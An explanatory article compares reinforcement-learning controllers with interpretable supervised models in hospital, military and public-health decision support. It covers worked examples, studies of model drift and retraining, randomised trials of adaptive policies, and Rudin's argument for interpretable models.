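# Adaptive learned controllers and interpretable supervised models in high-stakes decision support

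## What are the two kinds of system, and how do they differ?

Decision support systems are computer programs that process data to help people choose what to do. Hospitals use them to flag patients who may get worse, control rooms use them to suggest settings for a plant, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date such programs to the 1970s in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems. The early ones relied on intricate, hand-built decision trees, which are branching series of questions. Today developers more often let an algorithm find the rules in data.

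Arguments about AI in high-stakes work, where a wrong action can injure people or wreck equipment, often contrast interpretable supervised models with adaptive learned controllers. To build an interpretable supervised model, developers fit a simple model to past cases with known outcomes, get it approved and then leave it unchanged. To build an adaptive learned controller, they train a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, by letting it act and scoring the results. A few of these networks keep adjusting themselves in use.

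### Learning from labelled cases

Supervised learning starts from past cases whose correct answers somebody has already recorded. These answers are the labels. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which ward patients will need intensive care within a day. It gathers the records of several thousand earlier patients, each with some measurements and a label, yes or no. A fitting procedure searches for the weights that bring the model's predictions closest to the labels, and a developer can then round the weights to whole points. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

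- more than 24 breaths a minute: 2 points
- systolic blood pressure below 100: 2 points
- age over 75: 1 point
- new confusion: 1 point

A formula turns the total, *s*, into a probability *p*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - 0.7s}}$$

An 80-year-old with fast breathing and low blood pressure but no confusion scores 5, which gives a risk of about 38%. A younger patient whose only sign is fast breathing scores 2, which gives a risk of about 7%. A nurse can add up the points on paper and see where each one came from. This makes the score an interpretable model, meaning its form lets a person follow how it reaches an output.

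The score only predicts risk, so somebody has to add a threshold to turn it into an action. Suppose an early move to intensive care does an amount of good *B* for a patient who would have got worse, and an unnecessary move does an amount of harm *H*. Moving a patient with risk *p* then does more good than harm on average when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*). If *B* is four times *H*, the threshold is 20%, so the first patient moves and the second stays. The score and threshold together make a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The risks in this policy come from the data, but people had to judge how much harm a wasted bed does.

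### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces the policy directly. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual set-up. The learning program, called an agent, is in some state of the world and picks an action. The world moves to a new state, and the agent commonly receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent doesn't know at first how its actions change the state or what rewards they bring, so it has to learn from the results.

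For a pump that infuses a blood-pressure drug, the state might be the patient's pressure, heart rate and current dose. The actions are to raise, hold or lower the dose. A developer writes the reward, perhaps a few points for each hour in which the pressure stays in a safe range and a deduction for each sign of harm. Training then looks for the policy, π, with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

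Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *T* is the last step. 𝔼 is the average over all the ways events could unfold under the policy, since two patients can respond differently to the same dose. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The discount factor, γ, can determine what the system does. Suppose there are three hourly steps and γ = 0.9. A steep increase in the dose earns 5 points at once, then 0, then −4 as side effects arrive, for a return of 5 + 0 − 3.24 = 1.76. A gradual increase earns 1, 2 and 3, for a return of 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23, so training would favour it. If γ is below about 0.63, the steep increase has the higher return, even though the patient and the rewards are the same.

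A label gives the right answer whatever the model guessed, but a reward scores only the action the agent took, not the alternatives. So the agent must try other actions, usually in a simulator, or a developer must estimate their effects from records of what clinicians did (offline reinforcement learning). Actions also affect later states. A patient's collapse on the third day may result from a dose given on the first, and the algorithm has to work out which of the many earlier actions made the difference. Many RL methods therefore learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action. In deep RL, a neural network represents the value function, the policy or both.

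The advantage of reward is that it measures success. Developers can also train a policy on labels, by recording what expert pilots or doctors did and fitting a model to copy them, but that training doesn't measure whether the experts' actions worked.

### Three separate choices

Adaptive learned controllers and interpretable supervised models differ in three choices that a developer can make separately: whether to train on labels or on reward, whether to freeze the system after approval or let it keep learning, and whether to give it a form that people can read. These choices allow eight combinations, of which the two kinds of system are only two. Several of the others are in ordinary use or under active study.

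| System | Training signal | After approval | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score for ward patients | Labels | Frozen | Readable |
| Image classifier for X-rays | Labels | Frozen | Opaque |
| Spam filter that updates on users' reports | Labels | Learns online | Either |
| Dosing policy written as a small decision tree | Reward | Frozen | Readable |
| Large language model | Text, examples and reward | Usually frozen | Opaque |
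| Deep network that keeps tuning a plant | Reward | Learns online | Opaque |

Wood and colleagues complain that critics criticize "AI" in general when their objection fits only one type of system, and the table gives some support to this complaint. Concerns about systems that rewrite themselves don't apply to a frozen network, even if it learned everything from reward. If the objection is that nobody can read the network, it applies just as well to a classifier that learned from labels.

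Training sets a system's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. In a frozen system, they stay as they were at approval, regardless of how the system was trained. An online learning system changes them using new data while it operates. Aviation regulators make the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. A frozen system can still respond to its surroundings. The infusion pump lowers the dose when the pressure rises because its fixed policy maps the new state to a new action, much as a thermostat does. People often call this adapting, which can be confused with learning. The practical test is whether the system would apply the same policy next month to the same state, including anything it keeps in memory. A frozen system would, until the developer installs a new version.

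A policy learned from reward can still be readable if it takes the form of a decision tree. A developer can search for a good small tree directly, or train a deep network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. For example, a tree might start the drug if the patient's blood pressure is low and they have already had three litres of fluid, and otherwise give more fluid. Anyone on the ward can see which action follows, but it is harder to see why the rule works, because that depends on the reward and on how patients respond over the following hours. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* treats readable inputs, readable models of the environment and its rewards, and readable decision-making as separate goals. A tree makes the decision-making readable, but the inputs and the models may remain obscure.

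The image classifier is the reverse case. Radiologists label thousands of X-rays, a deep network learns to reproduce the labels, and the developer freezes it. This is supervised training as conventional as that of the points score, but nobody can follow a diagnosis through the network's millions of parameters. Developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces afterwards, such as a heat map of the pixels that counted most. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, retells a cautionary example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two heat maps for one photograph of a dog looked remarkably alike, although one showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps showed where the evidence was, but not how the network used it.

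Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained with a mix of signals. A developer first trains the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, using the text itself as the labels. The developer then usually trains it on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning (RL), where rewards come from people's ratings or from automatic checks on whether a program runs or a sum is correct. The developer normally freezes the parameters before release. If a user corrects the model halfway through a conversation, it changes course because the correction is now part of its input. The parameters don't change, so the next user's conversation starts without the correction.

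Readability also comes in degrees. Under tests that the survey takes from earlier work, a model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself. A decision tree is not automatically simulatable. A tree three questions deep has at most eight end points, but one twenty questions deep can have more than a million and would be harder to follow than a neural network with a handful of nodes. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes from Rudin the point that a system may be opaque because it is too complex for any human to understand or because its owner keeps its workings private. It argues that opacity is a spectrum that depends partly on who is looking. For example, a points score is a black box to the hospital that buys it if the vendor refuses to publish the weights.

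### Predictability, auditability and human control

In high-stakes use, the important questions are how a system behaves and what people can do about it. The vocabulary for this is loose, and much of the effort to define it more precisely has come from the debate over autonomous weapons. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), addresses two of the terms. Predictability means that a system does what people expect it to do, and understandability means that it does so for reasons people can make sense of.

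The study also distinguishes a system's technical predictability, roughly whether it performs in use as it did in testing, from its operational predictability, whether people can anticipate its individual actions. Its example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if the drone is consistent and exceptionally reliable, the people who launch it cannot say which way it will turn, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood accepts the example but doubts that it shows anything troubling, because a soldier or a fully deterministic program sent into the same tunnels would be unpredictable in the same sense. Wood thinks people should ask whether they can predict what the system will do *given* a particular input.

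That seems right but incomplete. It lets testers examine predictability, but they can try only a limited number of inputs. From here on, predictability therefore means how well people can foresee what a system will do, including in conditions nobody has tested.

A system can be predictable without being correct. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary developed from a panel of experts in engineering, medicine, aerospace and defence, distinguishes predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. For example, if a risk score always reads too low for teenagers, staff can learn this and allow for it. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) likewise calls an outcome predictable if people could have foreseen it when they deployed the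 system, whether or not the outcome is correct.

A manufacturer also cannot give a single figure for a system's predictability. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the institute's finding that predictability and understandability are not static or universally measurable, because both depend on the environment and on how well the user can understand the system. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that limiting a system's task, environment, and time and area of operation can make the consequences of using it more predictable. A hospital can set such limits without changing the software, for example by restricting a dosing system to adults on one ward.

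Users also form their own impression of how predictable a system is, and that impression may be wrong. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that most of the 20 online workers asked what "understanding an AI system" meant to them brought up predictability unprompted. For many people, understanding a system evidently consists largely of knowing what it will do next.

Specialists disagree about how far a user can predict a system without understanding it. Wood holds that a soldier who can reliably predict when a weapon will work and when it will fail may know enough to use it responsibly, even without being able to explain its choices. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by Article 36, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) treat understanding as a building block of prediction. Moyes compares the understanding users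 need to the working knowledge people have of an online calling platform, so they would not have to read code. But the speakers think a user should be able to state which outside conditions will trigger the weapon. If the weapon uses a network that has learned to recognise tanks, the user may be able to say only that it will attack things that look like tanks.

Asking where the predictions come from resolves much of this disagreement. If testing has covered the conditions of use, a record of past behaviour supports good predictions even when nobody knows the mechanism. Outside those conditions, the record is a much weaker guide, and knowledge of the mechanism is one of the few other bases for prediction. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can never use black boxes with complete confidence in how they will behave. That is a demanding standard, and a readable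 rule with a faulty sensor would not meet it either. Online learning makes prediction harder for both camps, because the track record then comes partly from an earlier version of the system. Moyes considers it plainly unacceptable for a weapon to change its own description of a target after activation, and Wood excludes learning in the field from his argument because it can introduce much deeper kinds of unpredictability.

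Auditability is how well an outsider can check a system before use and reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Spazian and colleagues list what a review must establish after a weapon is used: why the system behaved as it did, why the effects followed, and whether the people responsible had reasonably anticipated them and taken reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. Readability helps with the first question, but so does record-keeping. Nobody can reconstruct a points score without the measurements that went into it. An investigator can reproduce an opaque frozen network's decision from saved inputs (and saved random settings, if it uses any), though this doesn't explain the decision. If the network learns online, the investigator also needs a copy of its parameters from the moment of the decision.

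Human control means that people can, in practice, understand, refuse, stop and correct what a system recommends or does. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that such control requires people to be able to observe a system's status, predict its behaviour and influence what it does. She adds that people can control a weapon through its parameters (such as the type of target), the environment where they use it, and their interaction with it while it runs. The same scheme applies fairly easily to the infusion pump, since a hospital can cap the dose, restrict the pump to certain wards, and give the nurse a stop button.

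### Recommending an action and carrying it out

A nurse reads the points score and decides what to do. The infusion pump could also leave the decision to a nurse by displaying a suggested dose, or it could change the dose itself. Training doesn't determine which, so the same network with the same parameters can be used to suggest doses in one hospital and to set them in another.

Military writers distinguish the two kinds of system by the person's role. In Wood's terms, a human *in* the loop controls at least some of the system's functions and decisions, a human *on* the loop can override a system that otherwise acts by itself, and with the human *off* the loop the system runs without real-time supervision. Puscas applies the distinction to targeting. If a weapon system uses machine learning to detect and identify a target, but then presents it to an operator who decides whether to engage,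 she does not consider the system autonomous as such.

A recommendation is safer than an automatic action because a person can check it using information the system lacks. A nurse, for example, can look at the patient, notice that a sensor has slipped, or ring a doctor. But if a proper check takes two minutes and the decision allows ten seconds, the person has little to go on except the system's output and reputation. Approval then adds almost no information, and the policy in force is in effect the system's. An on-screen explanation may not help, since, as Wood observes, the pace of modern combat limits how far anyone can engage with a long one.

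Even at that speed, an operator may catch a glaring error, and it still matters whether the system needs approval or merely allows a veto. If the operator doesn't respond, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows a veto goes ahead. Which default is safer depends on the job. A missile defence system that waits for approval may act too late, while a drug pump that waits will often do less harm than one that acts without approval.

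The problem is older than machine learning. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system supplied information, and the crew had only minutes to decide whether to fire. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to a badly designed display, which made the crew think the airliner was descending towards them, and partly to overconfidence in Aegis, which kept them from challenging its identification. When there is so little time for a check, controls that people set in advance are more dependable, such as limits on which targets or doses the system may select, and on where and for how long it may run.

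## When does learning from feedback lead to better decisions?

A warship has one interceptor missile left, and a hostile drone is approaching. Shooting down the drone would prevent 3 units of damage. With probability *p*, a heavier missile will follow before the ship can reload, and stopping that one would prevent 10 units. If the interceptor never misses, holding fire prevents 10*p* units on average, so it is better than firing now when *p* is above 0.3.

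Suppose the crew relies on a classifier trained on labelled radar tracks, with a rule to fire at anything hostile. The classifier correctly labels the drone as hostile, and the ship fires. If *p* is 0.5, holding would have prevented 5 units on average, 2 more than firing. In that case, firing was the worse decision despite the correct label, because the rule didn't factor in what else the ship might need the interceptor for.

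### Planning with known probabilities

RL counts later rewards, so training on enough simulated attacks would produce a policy that holds fire here. *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine* (Banumathi, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and states that supervised models "cannot make sequential decisions". That is true of the fire-if-hostile rule, but a supervised model can also estimate *p* from records of earlier attacks, and comparing 3 with 10*p* then gives the right action.

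For longer attacks, a planner can use dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s that works backwards from the last possible threat. Let *V*ₜ(*k*) be the damage the ship can expect to prevent from threat *t* onwards with *k* interceptors left, and let *w*ₜ be the damage that threat *t* would do (zero if it never comes). Then

$$V_t(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{\,w_t + V_{t+1}(k-1),\; V_{t+1}(k)\,\}\right]$$

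The first term in the brackets is the value of firing and the second is the value of holding. The ship should fire when *w*ₜ is greater than *V*ₜ₊₁(*k*) − *V*ₜ₊₁(*k* − 1), the value of keeping the interceptor. With ten possible threats and four interceptors, the policy is a table of 40 thresholds, which an officer could use from a single printed page. A deep network becomes useful when there are too many situations to list, as in air combat, or when nobody can write down the probabilities but a simulator can generate examples.

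A health programme in India has used this combination of prediction and planning on a large scale. The charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening, and its health workers have time to phone only a few of them. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that chose whom to phone. A neural network uses details such as a mother's age, education and language to predict how likely she is to be listening next week with and without a call. A planning step then gives her a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the hypothetical reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. A mother who would listen without a call scores low, and so does one who wouldn't respond to a call, even if a classifier correctly identifies her as the most likely to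 drop out.

The researchers also tested what the network should learn. In a randomised trial with 9,000 mothers, one group received no calls. For the second group, the researchers trained the network to predict listening as accurately as possible. For the third, they trained the same network to maximise the listening its choice of calls would have produced, as estimated from past records. Health workers made 300 calls a week to each of these two groups for six weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 mother-weeks of listening relative to its starting level. Calls based on the accuracy-trained network prevented 181 of these losses, and calls based on the decision-trained network prevented 560. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution, because the accuracy-trained method had cut losses by 32% in an earlier trial with 23,003 mothers, against 10% here. Still, both groups used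 the same planning method and the same number of calls, so the result supports training on the quality of decisions, though it doesn't show whether a system should keep learning while in use.

### The cost of noticing a change

Suppose the enemy changes tactics and *p* falls to 0.1. Holding fire then prevents only 1 unit on average, so a ship with a fixed policy of holding fire prevents 2 fewer units per attack than it would by firing, or 100 fewer over fifty attacks.

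A learning policy can do better, but it needs evidence first. Suppose it switches to firing once the heavier missile has followed in no more than two of the last ten attacks. Ten attacks will produce that result about 93% of the time if *p* is 0.1, and about 5% of the time if *p* is still 0.5. The ship keeps holding fire during those ten attacks and loses 20 units. If the policy switches on time, that is its total loss over the fifty attacks, instead of 100.

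Switching back to holding fire is harder. Suppose a ship that fires must withdraw to reload, so its crew never finds out whether a heavier missile would have come. Once the policy has switched to firing, it can get more evidence about *p* only by occasionally holding fire, which researchers call exploration. The ship loses 2 units in each such trial while *p* is 0.1. If it holds fire in one attack out of ten and *p* returns to 0.5, ten trials take about a hundred attacks, and the ship loses 2 units in each of the other ninety, or 180 in total. Holding fire in every second attack would cut that loss to 20 units, but the ship would lose an average of 1 unit per attack for as long as *p* stayed low.

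None of this is necessary if feedback arrives regardless of the action. If the crew can see the heavier missile whatever action they take, they can keep count and put the new value of *p* into the old formula.

The simplest problems that need exploration are called bandits. A program repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose, and its choice doesn't affect the next case. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes adaptive experiments, which change as results come in, as a mature use of RL and notes that they often take this one-step form.

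### Testing travellers at the Greek border

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it had enough COVID-19 tests for about a sixth of arriving households. From August to the end of October, a bandit system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes the system and its results.

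Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped the passengers into types, by country and occasionally by region, and estimated each type's infection rate from the last two weeks of test results. It then gave each type an index that rose with the estimated rate and with the uncertainty around it. Eva assigned the next test to the type with the highest index and repeated the process until the tests or the passengers ran out.

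Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so an uncertain type would keep its high index all day and could receive thousands of tests. Eva therefore reduced a type's uncertainty as soon as it allocated a test, as if the expected result had already come back. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues recalculated the test allocations for 1 September 2020 with and without this correction in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. Without it, Eva would have tested more than half the passengers from a country with 0.54 infections per thousand, and only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With it, Eva tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

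After an early spike, about 40% of tests were exploratory, going to passengers whom a greedy policy, which always tests the types with the highest estimated infection rates, would have skipped. The average estimated infection rate among tested passengers was about 20% lower than a greedy policy would have achieved that day. In return, officials had recent data on countries where infections might suddenly rise. The designers tuned Eva so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. Some collaborators at first thought the exploratory tests wasteful, but charts of the uncertainty helped persuade them otherwise.

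To judge the results, Bastani and colleagues estimated what four other policies would have found with the same number of tests. One tested arrivals at random. The others favoured countries with more reported cases per head, more deaths per head, or a higher share of positive tests. The method, inverse propensity weighting, is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a policy would have done from records made under a different one. If Eva tested 80% of a country's passengers and found 8 infections, a policy that tested 20% of them would have found about 2, because Eva picked at random among passengers of the same type. In general,

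$$\hat{I} = \sum_k I_k \,\frac{q_k}{e_k}$$

where *I*ₖ is the number of infections Eva found among type *k*, *e*ₖ is the share of that type it tested, and *q*ₖ is the share the other policy would have tested. The table gives the estimates for every 100 infections that Eva found.

| Policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 100 | 100 |
| Random testing | 54 | 73 |
| By cases per head | 69 | 92 |
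| By deaths per head | 73 | 89 |
| By share of tests positive | 80 | 87 |

In the peak season, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infections as random testing and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the policies based on public figures. A Nature Asia press release conflated the two comparisons and reported nearly twice as many for both. The paper gives infections only on an anonymised scale, but its averages of 5,300 tests a day and two positives per thousand suggest roughly ten a day. Eva's lead shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%, because choosing whom to test matters less when a larger share can be tested. The estimates have standard deviations of about 9 to 12 percentage points, so October's lead over the policies based on public figures could be chance.

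Fresh test results were clearly useful. When the researchers tried to predict from public data which countries' travellers had an infection rate above 0.5%, four of their five models did little better than guessing. But the four policies compared with Eva all ignored its test results. The researchers did not estimate how many infections a greedy policy, which uses those results but does not explore, would have found over the season. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for the value of feedback than for the value of exploration.

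Eva was also much easier to inspect than a deep network. It kept learning from feedback while in use, but officials could look up the index for each country and compare it with other evidence. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review, found that few RL projects in its field had solved large problems in practice, and named Eva as an exception.

### How frozen models decay, and what retraining recovers

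Eva discarded old results after about two weeks, whereas a frozen model may rely on its training data for years. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of relying on old data by replaying five years of records from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model estimates each emergency patient's chance of admission, and the sum of these chances forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. They compared a frozen version with versions retrained at nine intervals, from a week to three years.

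Without retraining, the model's forecasts were off by 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and by 10.6 in the first half of 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.5 beds to 1.8. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly over the whole period, with an average error of 2.7 beds against 2.6, and needed a quarter of the computing. The average error was 4.1 beds with yearly retraining and 7.7 with none.

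The frozen model still ranked patients fairly well. Given one child who was admitted and one who went home, it gave the admitted child the higher probability 85% of the time in 2019 and 80% in 2024. But its probabilities had become too low, which can cause harm when a decision depends on a threshold. If a patient's true risk is 30% and an outdated model gives 15%, a rule that calls for action at 20% will not trigger. A hospital that monitors only how well the model ranks patients could miss this error.

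Retraining doesn't always recover so much. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that a frozen model at a general hospital in the same city had an average error of 7.4 beds a day over six years. Retraining reduced this to 4.0 when done half-yearly and 4.5 when done quarterly, but the difference between the two schedules was not significant. Even with retraining, the error grew over the years. One likely reason is that each retraining used all earlier data, so a recent change in who came to the hospital carried little weight. Eva's two-week window avoids this, but a short window works only where results arrive in large numbers.

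Other long follow-ups also found mixed results. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked three clinical models for ten years and updated each one when monitoring showed that its probabilities had drifted. The updates stabilised the probabilities of all three models but restored accuracy only for the one predicting readmission, not for those predicting death and pneumonia. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of a fraud detector that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher but also declined. Some of that decline may reflect a drop in fraud, since F1 tends to fall when fraud is rarer.

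Retraining on a fixed schedule can also waste effort. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared retraining every year for nine years with updating only when monitoring detected a change. The second approach needed one retraining and two smaller corrections, scored 73% lower on the study's measure of cost and kept most of the accuracy gain. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best schedule depends on the costs of retraining and of mistakes, and on how well the current and future models will perform.

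Retraining the bed forecasts needs no exploration, because the hospital records who was admitted whatever the model predicted. Each day's patients therefore provide new labels at no extra risk. An insurer, however, finds out whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can end up with a model of the wrong pattern, since the frauds that the model missed never enter the training data. The paper recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with a higher chance for the more suspicious ones. This means that even with an ordinary supervised model, the insurer has to give up some investigations of its most suspicious claims to learn about the others, the same tradeoff a bandit makes when it explores.

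### Trials of adaptive and fixed policies

Better forecasts don't guarantee better outcomes, and Eva's advantage was an estimate. Randomised trials provide a more direct test, and several appeared in 2025 and 2026. Most concern choosing messages or lessons, where a poor choice does little harm.

The clearest success comes from a five-month programming course for school students in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all the students the same teaching material and chatbot tutor. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest. Among the 770 students analysed, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI.

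The Taipei algorithm did most of its learning before the course began, when the researchers used a pilot study to calibrate a model of how students improve with practice. During the course, the algorithm updated its estimate of each student's ability after every problem, simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem from the best one. As in the interceptor example, it planned with a model whose main parameters came from earlier data. The policy responded to each student, but its success is weak evidence for letting a policy rewrite itself during use.

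Learning during the trial played a larger part in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One group received no messages, another received random messages, and a third received messages chosen by a fixed rule based on a survey of what kept each person from exercising. For the fourth group, a bandit that the researchers retrained weekly chose the messages. In the first month, the bandit group's daily steps rose by 238 more than the fixed-rule group's. By the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, the difference had shrunk to 135 steps and was no longer statistically significant. The bandit group still did better than the group without messages, by 210 steps.

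The fixed rule did no better than random messages, so it was a weak baseline. The features that most influenced the bandit's predictions, such as earlier step counts, weight and age, were stable, so a policy trained on the first few weeks of data and then frozen might have done nearly as well. The trial did not test one. Only 7,711 participants had enough data for the main analysis, which makes a small difference harder to interpret.

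In India's Kilkari programme, the gain was smaller but statistically clearer. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) compared random call times with a bandit that learned when mothers tend to answer by pooling data from mothers with similar habits. Over two weeks, mothers in the bandit group answered 46.3% of calls, against 44.8% in the random group. The bandit group was already half a percentage point ahead before the learning phase, though that gap could have been chance. For a programme with more than ten million registered mothers, even one extra answer per hundred calls may be worth having. The trial didn't compare the bandit with a fixed timetable based on each mother's past answers, which would have been a harder test.

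In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,121 adults to receive text messages chosen by reinforcement learning, messages chosen at random, or daily questions about their mood with no advice. Symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter across the trial, and those of anxiety by nearly as much, with no significant difference between the groups.

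Too little feedback may explain the result. The algorithm fitted a separate model for each person, choosing among six kinds of message, or none, and three times of day. Over sixty days, it received at most sixty mood ratings per person, and moods vary for many reasons besides a text message. The messages it chose for the RL group were nearly as random as those sent to the random group. People received about eight messages of each kind on average, and nobody in either group received more than 18 of any one kind.

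### Where adaptation gains little

Learning during use improves decisions when a decision recurs often, its results arrive soon, and conditions stay stable long enough for the system to use what it has learned. In the interceptor example, the learner needed ten attacks to detect a change. If the enemy changed tactics every ten attacks, the learner would detect each change only as the tactics changed again.

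The same limit applies to rare decisions. Distinguishing an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% takes 500 tests, which Greece could carry out with a tenth of a day's capacity. A hospital that faced a choice with similar odds once a week would need nearly ten years to collect as many results. Pooling data from many hospitals shortens the wait, but only if their patients respond similarly.

Slow feedback is a problem even when decisions are frequent. Eva needed a correction for a two-day delay. If a treatment's benefit appears only after five years, doctors will treat thousands more patients before the first result arrives. Developers can reward an early sign instead, such as a blood test result, but the policy will then learn to improve that result whether or not it predicts survival.

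Adaptation also helps little when the same action suits nearly everyone. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) used data from past randomised experiments to estimate how adaptive policies would have performed. The adaptive policies beat fixed allocation when groups responded differently, but added little when groups responded alike. An organisation with such data can run this check before paying for a learning system.

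The harm a bad trial can do matters as much as the number of trials. An operator can try a slightly different cooling setting in a data centre and reverse it if temperatures rise. Doctors can't give septic patients random doses to see what happens, so researchers try to learn sepsis treatment policies from hospital records. For a one-off decision, such as whether to fire the last interceptor in a war's first attack, the outcome comes too late to improve the choice. Any learning has to happen beforehand, from records or simulation, and a policy that is fixed before use can include all of it.

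## Does choosing an interpretable model cost performance?

Developers who fix a policy before use can give it any form, from a three-rule list to a deep network, and many assume that the readable forms perform worse. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this assumption with a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart was not based on data and its axes had no scale. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

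### Why a simple model may be enough

Rudin's argument begins with post-hoc explanations, which are often simpler models that imitate an opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, its owner could use it for the decisions and discard the original. An owner who still needs the original therefore has an explanation that is sometimes wrong. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and users can't tell which people from the explanation alone.

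An explanation can also match a model's output while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely a person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, so it accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS appears to use its inputs nonlinearly, so a linear model of its scores can give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it.

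Some explanations are limited enough to avoid this problem. A lender can tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan with $1,000 less debt, and confirm this by running the model again. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for statements like this. Her better objection is that several changes might reverse the decision, and the lender doesn't know which one the applicant could most easily make.

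Rudin finds that opaque models often don't predict much better than interpretable ones when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of earlier arrests. This weakens the case for accepting imperfect explanations of opaque models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, an interpretable model did as well as a black box and won a prize, although the organisers had asked for a black box and an explanation of it.

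To explain why this might happen in so many fields, Rudin uses the idea of a *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here *F* is the family of models being considered, *L* is the error rate, *f*\* is the best model anyone has found, and ε is the extra error people will tolerate. Suppose the best model classifies 80% of 1,000 test patients correctly. That figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test may not show that the model is better than a rival scoring 79%. Many different models may be this close. Rudin reasons that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

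She presents this as a hypothesis. It doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for a given problem, and finding one can be hard. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, searches for the list of if–then rules that minimises

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

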